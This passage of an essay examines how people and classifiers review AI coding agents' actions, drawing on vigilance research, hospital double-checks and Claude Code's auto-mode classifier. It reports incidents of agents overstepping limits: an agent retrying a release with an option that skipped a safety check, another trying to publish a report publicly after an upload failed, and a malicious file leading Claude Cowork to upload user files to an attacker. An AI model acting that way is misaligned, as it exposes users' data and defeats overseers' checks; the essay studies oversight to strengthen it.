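A mistake in the boundary can also go unnoticed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a sealed virtual machine that could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly" and the data left anyway. Companies' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual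 machine, so isolating the agent made it harder to watch.

### Sending people only the risky actions

Routing by risk reserves human or automated review for the actions most likely to do harm. Auto mode does this in three tiers. Tools that cannot change anything run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier.

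Actions that the router wrongly classifies as safe get no review. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as risky, and people disagree about that. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a threshold that suits one team could easily interrupt another too often or let through actions it would want to review.

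Wang and colleagues expected only this kind of screening to combine low fatigue with high security, and in May 2026 they found no product using it. Auto mode seems close to what they had in mind.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

An agent can also ask for approval once, for a whole plan, instead of at every step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, so they are at least not approving plans by reflex. A plan also shows the purpose of the steps, which is often unclear from a single command.

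The drawback of plan review is that approval comes before the agent has done anything. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, but an agent that meets an error halfway through may improvise. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. No reviewer would have found that step in the plan, and the classifier stopped it. Plan review can therefore replace many routine prompts, but the agent's actions still need monitoring for departures from the plan.

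Researchers could easily test whether people review plans better than permission prompts. They could plant the same dangerous step in a plan for some developers and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how often each group missed it.

### Rotation and more reviewers

Hospitals limit shifts, and a company could do the same for reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. Turan's formula gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. If the dangerous actions are evenly spread among 125 requests, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 misses about 52% of them. If two such reviewers split the requests equally, they miss about 23%, and if four do, they miss between 1% and 2%.

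In practice the gain would be much smaller, because the model assumes fresh reviewers are perfect. If real reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, replacing every tired reviewer with a fresh one would raise the share of dangers caught from about 5% to about 17%. About 83% would still get through, and the company would have to pay for the extra reviewers.

Rotation also causes a problem when someone takes over in the middle of a task. They don't know what the developer asked for or what the agent has already tried, so they would need a statement of the task as clear as a doctor's written order.

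### Users who reduce the load themselves

If a company does not reduce the number of approval prompts, its users will find ways to do so themselves. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules permit almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to all users or only to those with rules, but even in the latter case, about a quarter of all users had removed most of the protection that prompts offer.

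Some users switch permission prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

Something similar has happened in hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some, staff disabled or avoided the alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not sustain the work of answering them. When staff avoid alerts, asking them about fatigue may not reveal it. Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt less fatigue from useless alerts,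 and one explained that they didn't rely on the alerts.

Users who switch off approval prompts may still oversee the agent. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that experienced users did so about twice as often, but also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Instead of making a decision at every step, they intervened occasionally. That may suit someone who watches one agent closely, but it is harder to do with several agents at once, and interrupting an agent cannot restore a file it has already deleted.

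The damage caused by automatic approval is hard to estimate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to the harm in 80 of them, or 28%. Users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. However, a similar share of Claude Code sessions begin in bypass mode, which turns off the prompts. The comparison is rough because the reports also cover other tools, but they do not show that sessions without prompts are more dangerous than sessions in which people click through them.

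A company that adds prompts should allow for users who will bypass them. Suppose people who answer prompts miss half of the harmful actions, and a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode, without prompts. If harmful actions are equally common in both kinds of session, the overall miss rate is 62.5%. The company then adds prompts that cut the miss rate to 40% among people who answer them, but the extra clicking raises the share of sessions in bypass mode to half. The overall miss rate rises to 70%. Anthropic's figures don't cover how many users would react this way, so a company would have to measure this before assuming that stricter prompts had made its agents safer.

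## Errors that remain when the reviewer is fresh and undisturbed

Even in good conditions, people make and miss many errors. Nurses in Sydney made clinical errors in 25.3% of uninterrupted drug administrations, and Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. A company could give its reviewers quiet rooms, short shifts and well-timed prompts, and they could still miss many errors.

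Some of these misses happen because attention drifts when nothing is going on. Others happen because reviewers learn that danger is rare and stop expecting it. Often, though, a reviewer is alert and willing to object but doesn't know what evidence would reveal the error.

### Watching when nothing happens

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943.

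Mackworth had people watch a "clock" whose pointer moved in regular steps and report when it occasionally took a double step. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10% over the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. At least half of the loss usually came in the first 15 minutes, so even a rested watcher soon begins to miss more signals.

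*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth also found ways to reduce or prevent the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call, and telling people how well they were doing all worked, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These results fit Altmann and colleagues' point that an interruption can refresh fading attention.

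Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some early theories held that monotonous tasks provide too little stimulation to keep people alert. Later researchers argued that watching is tiring because it uses up a limited mental capacity. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites work showing that staying vigilant in stressful conditions takes hard mental effort. The theories lead to different practical advice, since a tired watcher needs rest and an understimulated one needs something to do. Klein and Feltmate think no single theory will explain all the results.

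There is some evidence that too little work does harm. In several experiments from the 1960s, people watched between six and 36 sources at once for hours, and their detection hardly declined over that time, although they missed many signals throughout. Other researchers got a similar result by making the task more mentally demanding. But when Loeb and colleagues raised the demands beyond a fairly low level, people did worse and the decline returned. In another experiment, detection declined faster when people watched three displays. These results, which the National Academies call perplexing, don't show how much work would suit a person supervising AI agents.

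Mackworth's findings also apply less directly to approval prompts, because his double steps were over in a moment, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. The vigilance decrement should therefore matter most for people who watch agents live. They would also do worse when events come quickly, because detection falls as more harmless events go past, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same.

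### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Someone who reports fewer signals after an hour may have become worse at noticing them or less willing to report doubtful ones. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities.

Suppose each action an agent proposes gives the reviewer an impression of danger that we can express as a score. Dangerous actions score higher on average than harmless ones, but scores vary within both groups, so some harmless actions look worse than some dangerous ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The reviewer refuses any action that scores above the decision threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so reducing both requires greater sensitivity.

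In vigilance experiments, correct detections and false alarms usually fall together, which suggests that people's threshold for reporting a signal rises. Researchers still dispute whether sensitivity falls as well. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Critics replied that when people make almost no false alarms to begin with, a rising threshold can look like falling sensitivity. It is also hard to distinguish a person who has stopped looking from one who has become more cautious about reporting.

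The threshold may rise because people start out expecting more signals than there are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. If so, Anthropic's testers may have blocked fewer commands late in their sessions because they had learned what to expect, even if they weren't tired.

### One dangerous action in 1,000

Suppose one of an agent's 1,000 actions is dangerous and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 2, so the typical dangerous action scores 2 and the typical harmless one scores 0. With a threshold of 1, halfway between them, the reviewer would miss 16% of dangerous actions and refuse 16% of harmless ones. The reviewer would needlessly refuse about 159 of every 1,000 actions, or about 188 for each dangerous action stopped, while someone who approved everything would make only one mistake.

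If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

d′/2 + ln(β)/d′,

where β is the number of harmless actions for each dangerous one, multiplied by the cost of a needless refusal and divided by the cost of a miss. If both mistakes cost the same, β is 999 and the best threshold is 1 + 6.9/2, or about 4.5. Hardly any dangerous action would look bad enough to reach it.

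| Cost of a miss compared with a needless refusal | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions refused per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 99% | Almost none |
| 100 times as high | 56% | 16 |
| 1,000 times as high | 16% | 159 |

The halfway threshold is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. Missing an action that would delete a company's database may well be that bad. But the reviewer notices a needless refusal immediately, because the agent stops working, and may never find out about a miss. At 100 prompts a day, a dangerous action arrives about once every ten working days, and nearly everything the reviewer experiences in between is a reason to approve more readily.

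Some experiments suggest that people adjust their threshold until they report signals about as often as signals occur. A reviewer who did this would refuse one action in 1,000 and, with the same sensitivity, catch only 13% of the dangerous ones. The 13% is based on an assumed sensitivity of 2, and a reviewer who could recognise danger more easily would do much better.

Reviewers also have to learn how often the agent goes wrong, and that rate may change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that remembers earlier work changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. A threshold that suited the agent last month may be too high now.

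### Experiments with rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People in such search tasks can look at each image for as long as they want, so these results are more relevant to approval prompts than Mackworth's.

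Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

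If rarity caused the whole difference between the laboratory and the clinic, it accounted for 60% of the misses in the clinic, compared with about a third for interruptions in the Toronto experiment with nurses. But the two settings differ in other ways, and more distraction in the clinic could explain part of the gap. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary rarity alone, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

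A higher threshold doesn't seem to explain all of the increase in misses either. The radiologists flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If they had been equally able to tell diseased cases from healthy ones in both places, that change in threshold would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. The rest of the increase suggests that they also examined the images less effectively in the clinic, although the estimate is rough because there were only 50 cases of each kind.

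Mind wandering could be one reason fresh, undisturbed reviewers still miss rare problems. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the rarity of the target explained little more of the difference in misses.

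If this is right, rare targets cause misses partly because looking for them is boring. But when no target was present, people who searched for rare targets did not clearly report more mind wandering than the others. This is odd, because the empty displays should have been what bored them. People who have just spotted a target may also be more likely to say they were concentrating, which alone could make mind wandering look like the cause of misses. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

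Most laboratories can't test how well people catch a dangerous action that occurs once in 1,000 actions, because participants would need to judge thousands of harmless items. A phone game about airport security provided enough data. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for particular items, and illegal items as a whole were more common. An agent can likewise do harm in many ways, each much rarer than harm in general.

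Giving people more time is not a reliable solution. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier attempts, including one that made people wait before answering and others that showed them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Neither method removed the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses may be hasty key presses. Letting reviewers withdraw an approval shortly after giving it might prevent those misses.

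### Not knowing what would reveal the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people missed many defects that were neither rare nor hard to see with the right test. The 36 participants, who all knew some Python, each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's first version was correct for two functions, visibly broken for two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

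In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up gym members' charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. But if a participant entered a charge and an equal refund, the code would return the full charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The published counts show what happened to the rest.

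| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect in 35 of the 71 cases, so the paper goes too far in concluding that they never did. But in 34 of the 43 failures, participants never had that evidence in front of them, and in most of those 34 cases they had made some effort to check.

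Rarity can't explain these misses, because the agent's first version was wrong in two thirds of the tasks. Tiredness is also unlikely to explain them, because participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks then, but they aimed their tests better and interpreted the results better. Practice may have helped as well as feedback, which Mackworth also found to improve detection.

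Participants had little idea when they were failing. They fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 cases, but fixed the timetable defect, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes, in only one of 12. Their average confidence was 4.5 out of 5 on the refund task and 4.1 on the timetable task. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Asking reviewers how sure they were would have done little to help a company decide which work to recheck.

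Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that slowing everyone down would help. Knowledge of programming seems to have mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

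Signal detection theory helps explain why greater suspicion is not enough. If a test passes whether or not the code is defective, its result adds nothing to the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell defective code from sound code. A more suspicious reviewer who relied on that test would only reject more good work along with the bad. To do better, the reviewer needs a test whose result depends on whether the defect is present.

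### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions, even when they are wrong, instead of looking for other evidence. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* appear to have shown it when, despite the warning, they took a passed check as proof that the code was correct. Others asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests, which can be useful only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

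A failure seemed to restore scrutiny only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks. If it is real, a reviewer whose agent succeeds hundreds of times in a row will get very few reminders to look closely.

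In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier experiments on automation. As more of a task was automated, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned properly. But they understood the situation less well, and they coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

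The experiments long predate today's coding agents, which choose nearly all their own actions. Still, the results support Bainbridge's point that people who rely on capable automation are less prepared when they have to intervene. A company that reduces load by handing more decisions to a machine may not notice this harm until something goes wrong.

### Whether these causes are stressors too

A supporter of healing environments could object that these examples are just more stressors. A monotonous stream of harmless prompts and a tool that hides what its tests cover both make error more likely, and the designer would be responsible for both.

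Errors with different causes need different remedies. Reviewers who suffer from noise or interruption need less of it, bored reviewers need more to do, and reviewers who lack evidence need better tests or more information. Taking things away can even make matters worse, because a reviewer with a silent room, no calls and almost no prompts is in much the same position as Mackworth's clock watchers.

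The objection is strongest for filters that remove harmless prompts, because they both reduce load and make dangerous actions less rare. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, and a filter removes 950 of the 999 harmless actions but keeps the one dangerous action. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who sets the best threshold would miss about 9% of dangerous actions instead of 56%. Needless refusals would also fall slightly, from 16 to 13.

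Real filters would probably help less. As in content moderation, they would leave people the harder cases, so the reviewer's sensitivity would fall. In Yan's experiment, people who saw a higher share of unrequested actions blocked no more of them. A filter also does not help a reviewer who does not know what would reveal the error.

There is less evidence about how to make a reviewer's work more active. Becker and colleagues found that mixing known targets into a search helped people find rare targets, mainly when the known targets looked like the real ones. *Looks Fine to Me* addresses missing evidence by proposing software that shows what a passed check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested. The researchers have not tried this yet, but in the gym task, a note that no test had included a refund might have been enough.

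## What second reviewers, automated checks and competence tests achieve

A note that no test had covered refunds would help a programmer only if they read it and then tested refunds. A check can stop an error even if the reviewer never notices it. Hospitals have relied on such checks for decades. The most familiar is a check by a second nurse, which seems to achieve much less than its popularity suggests.

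### Why a second reviewer needs to be independent

Suppose two people review every action and either of them can stop it. A harmful action gets through only if both miss it, so the miss rate for the pair is

m × s,

where m is the first reviewer's miss rate and s is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. If their misses are independent, s is just the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful actions would then miss 4% between them. But if the second misses 80% of what the first let through, the pair misses 16%, and the company is paying two people for slightly better work than one.

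The second reviewer often already knows the first reviewer's answer. A nurse who asks a colleague "this is five milligrams, isn't it?" has told the colleague what answer to expect. Hospital researchers call this a primed check.

Keeping reviewers apart prevents priming, but they can still miss the same errors because some are hard for everyone. Suppose 80 of every 100 errors are easy and 20 are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 20 errors. Two reviewers working separately would both miss 13, nearly all of them hard, rather than the four predicted by multiplying their overall 20% miss rates.

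A good second reviewer misses different errors from the first. People and models may complement each other in this way. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. If their misses had been independent, about 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, and 10.4% did. Their misses were close to independent, but the testers caught too few commands for this to matter much.

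### Double-checking on hospital wards

Children's hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose, because a child's dose usually has to be calculated. The largest test of this rule is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), by Westbrook and colleagues. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's record, without knowing how the nurses had checked the dose.

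The rule applied to 3,563 of the doses, and nurses double-checked 93.5% of them. But only 36 of the checks, covering 1% of these doses, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

Where the rule applied, double-checked doses were not significantly less likely to contain an error than the rest (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). That range is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, partly because the comparison group was small, with only 231 doses for which nurses skipped or didn't finish the check. The study also found too few independent checks to show much about their effect. It is safer to conclude that nurses mostly did primed checks even though the rule called for independent ones.

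For another 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of them. The double-checked doses did have fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because of a real doubt gets a more careful one. But nurses were also more likely to make optional checks after 6 p.m. and when they weren't multitasking, so calmer conditions may explain some of the difference.

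*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, calls primed checking "performative at best". Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and they used primed checks to get the signatures when they had too little time or staff for a better check. Some nurses also thought the second check was pointless when neither the patient nor the dose had changed for days. Eze and colleagues describe a worse practice in three South African intensive care units, where nurses carried a label to colleagues who signed it without looking at the vial, the chart or the patient.

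*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or ignore double-checking rules. Interruptions, heavy workload, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse all made double-checks less likely. Among 48 nurses in one British survey, 85% named interruptions as a barrier. The stressors that cause errors on a ward therefore also make nurses less likely to do the check meant to catch them.

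Second checks are least independent where independence would be most useful. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps more than 90% of the time, but calculated the dose independently in only 30% of cases. Junior nurses in some of the studies were also reluctant to challenge senior ones, and a second check doesn't help if the reviewer finds an error but doesn't report it.

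Evidence that double-checking reduces errors is limited. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found only three good studies. One reported significantly fewer errors, one found no difference, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* reports an audit of errors in public and private hospitals. Errors were less likely to be harmful where two people had checked the medicine. But the audit compared errors only with one another, so it cannot show how many errors the double-checks prevented.

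*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Of the units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug, 27% reported five or more errors a year, compared with 69% of those that double-checked only the most dangerous drugs and 38% of those with no double-check. This is weak evidence for checking every drug, because units with partial checks were more likely to report that many errors than units with none. Units that have had serious errors may introduce checks for dangerous drugs, or units that check them may be better at noticing and reporting errors. Either explanation seems more likely than a partial check doing more harm than none.

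### Bar codes

In a bar-code check, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software warns the nurse if they don't match the order. The nurse's expectations don't influence the software, and it applies the same check to every dose throughout a shift.

Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, observed 14,041 doses at an American teaching hospital that was introducing bar-code checks. Excluding timing errors, nurses made mistakes in 11.5% of doses on units without bar codes and 6.8% on units with them. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6% of doses. Neither the French trial of vests nor the study of mandatory double-checks found a significant benefit. The Dutch study of tabards reported a larger fall in errors than the bar-code study, but it covered only 313 doses.

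The hospital did not assign the system at random, so other changes may have contributed. Along with the bar-code check, it introduced an electronic record of what each patient should receive. Errors in copying out orders fell from 6.1% to zero, presumably because staff no longer copied orders by hand. That part of the gain came from removing a task, which is closer to reducing load than to adding a check.

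A matching code shows that the nurse is holding the drug the doctor ordered for that patient, but not that the doctor ordered the right drug or that the nurse will inject it at the right speed. Nurses in two Dutch hospitals told researchers that the software could complete five of the seven steps of a double-check, leaving two for a person. This division seems sensible, as long as the second nurse still pays attention to those two steps.

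Nurses can also work around a scanner. Eze and colleagues cite a study of four Dutch hospitals in which nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 bar-coded administrations. Workarounds were especially common in the evening round. A check that users often partly bypass can still reduce errors, but its miss rate in a laboratory would be a poor guide to its miss rate on a ward.

Safety engineers would expect a scanner to do better than a rule, because their "hierarchy of controls" ranks remedies that remove a hazard or build in a barrier above instructions, warnings and training. *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors* (Koeck, Young and colleagues, 2021) applied this ranking to 20 studies of children's care. Of the 44 measures in those studies, 33 were instructions, training or similar. Studies that included a higher-ranked measure were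 more likely to report fewer errors.

The comparison is rough, because few of the studies had a proper control group and many tested several measures together. One American intensive care unit introduced bar codes, independent double-checks with a checklist, and a "distraction-free zone" marked by a mat on the floor, along with staff training and other changes. Drug errors that harmed patients fell from 33 in 2010 to 3 in 2011, and stayed low for the next two years. Nobody can tell how much of this drop came from the checks and how much from the distraction-free zone or the other changes.

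### A classifier that looks twice

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is the closest equivalent of a bar-code scanner for an AI agent. Its task is harder because a scanner compares two codes, while the classifier has to classify actions by whether they are dangerous and whether the user authorised them. Anthropic explained the design in an engineering post in March 2026.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. In the first stage, it gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and go ahead immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again in a second stage, reasoning step by step before it decides. This saves money because the slow, expensive reasoning happens only for the few actions that look suspicious.

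Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless real actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

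Adding a second nurse can only reduce missed errors, because either nurse can stop a dose. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so its second stage can only release actions that the first stage would have blocked, and this makes the classifier miss more. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage released about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

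For the hypothetical agent with 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, the first stage alone would block 84 harmless actions and miss 0.7 harmful ones on average. Both stages together would block four harmless actions and miss 1.7 harmful ones. The second stage therefore avoids about 80 false alarms for each extra miss. Adding it would do more harm than good if a miss were more than about 80 times as harmful as a false alarm, as some misses are. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, that threshold would rise to nearly 800 times.

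These rates are uncertain. With only 52 real cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. More reasoning did not help much either, because the evidence of what the user wanted was ambiguous.

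Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In its later test, people approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that few users review that carefully.

The classifier is an added check, but it also reduces the load on people. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm causes a retry rather than an interruption. The software notifies the user only if blocks accumulate, and if no user is present, it ends the session instead.

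Anthropic also had to deal with workarounds by both users and agents. Users' "always allow" rules would have let some of the riskiest actions skip the classifier, so auto mode suspends the broadest rules, although Anthropic admits its list of them is bound to be incomplete. In one internal incident, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

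Other models may make poor second reviewers if nobody tells them what to look for. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents office jobs among simulated colleagues and asked five models to grade the results. Without a list of each task's specific requirements, four of the five missed more than half of the failed attempts. A company that asks a second model whether the first one's work "looks right" is unlikely to get a much better check than a primed nurse would provide.

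### Experience and planted errors

A company could choose better reviewers instead of adding more. In hospitals, years of experience predict errors poorly, though they are the easiest evidence of ability to obtain. Westbrook, Woods and colleagues found that experience did not protect the Sydney nurses against clinical errors. Berdot and colleagues also found no association between experience and error rates in the French vest trial.

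Neither finding means that skill is useless. Senior nurses may look after sicker patients, and Berdot and colleagues tested each factor separately, without correcting for the others. They also found no association between errors and the number of patients in a nurse's care, which is an equal problem for the case for reducing load. Inexperienced nurses may partly make up for what they don't know by being careful. Zhao and colleagues reported that nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional double-check, and nurses who knew a drug well were less likely to.

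Specific knowledge seems to be a better guide to how well someone will review. In the experiment with silent defects in an agent's code, knowledge of programming seemed to help, but experience with AI agents did not. A test for reviewers should therefore measure whether they can find the errors that occur in the work they will review.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* planted eight hazards in a simulated room where hospital staff had to prepare and give an opioid. The median participant identified or avoided six of them, but only 55% of participants noticed that the patient had a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the record. The median participant performed one of the seven steps of the double-check.

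Doctors were more likely to identify the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. A doctor and a nurse might therefore miss fewer errors between them than two nurses with the same average score.

Planted errors are very useful in AI oversight because they let a company measure a reviewer's miss rate, which it can't do from the approval rate alone. But estimating a miss rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points takes almost 100 planted errors per reviewer, or four or five months at one a day. Planting them faster would make errors less rare, so the reviewer would probably look harder than usual.

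Automated checks also need to be tested with deliberate errors, and unlike human reviewers, they won't behave differently because they suspect a test. For CoworkerBench, Barres and colleagues wrote roughly seven deliberately wrong solutions to each task and confirmed that the relevant checks rejected them and that every check accepted a correct example. A company could do this for its own checks in an afternoon and repeat it whenever the agent changes.

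### Whether a better model is a more reliable one

Before using a model, a company can look at its scores on standard tests, which usually report an average success rate. A company that deploys the model also needs to know whether it will succeed again on a task it has already done correctly.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Each model attempted a set of research tasks and a set of customer service tasks five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose steadily over the period. The researchers' combined measure of reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents,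 shows broadly the same pattern.

More capable models did improve in some respects. The newest ones broke the rules of the customer service tasks less often, and most estimated their overall success rate more accurately. But smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can do a task in more ways.

Their measure of consistency may also have contributed. Their formula for consistent outcomes divides the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that task. But when every result is either a success or a failure, the success rate determines the variance, so all tasks with mixed results get the same score, whether the model succeeded once or four times out of five. In effect, the formula counts the tasks on which all five results agree. A model that fails a task all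 five times counts as perfectly consistent on it, so a weak model can earn a good score.

Newer evaluations avoid this problem by counting only repeated success. In CoworkerBench, the best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, succeeded in 68.2% of single attempts. Over three attempts, it solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a wider gap for an older agent that operates a computer through its screen. Over ten attempts, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%.

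An average score can hide changes in the scores for individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions. One model's score changed on 18% of them and another's on 46%. But over all the tasks in the study, no model's average rose by more than 0.03, because gains and losses cancelled out.

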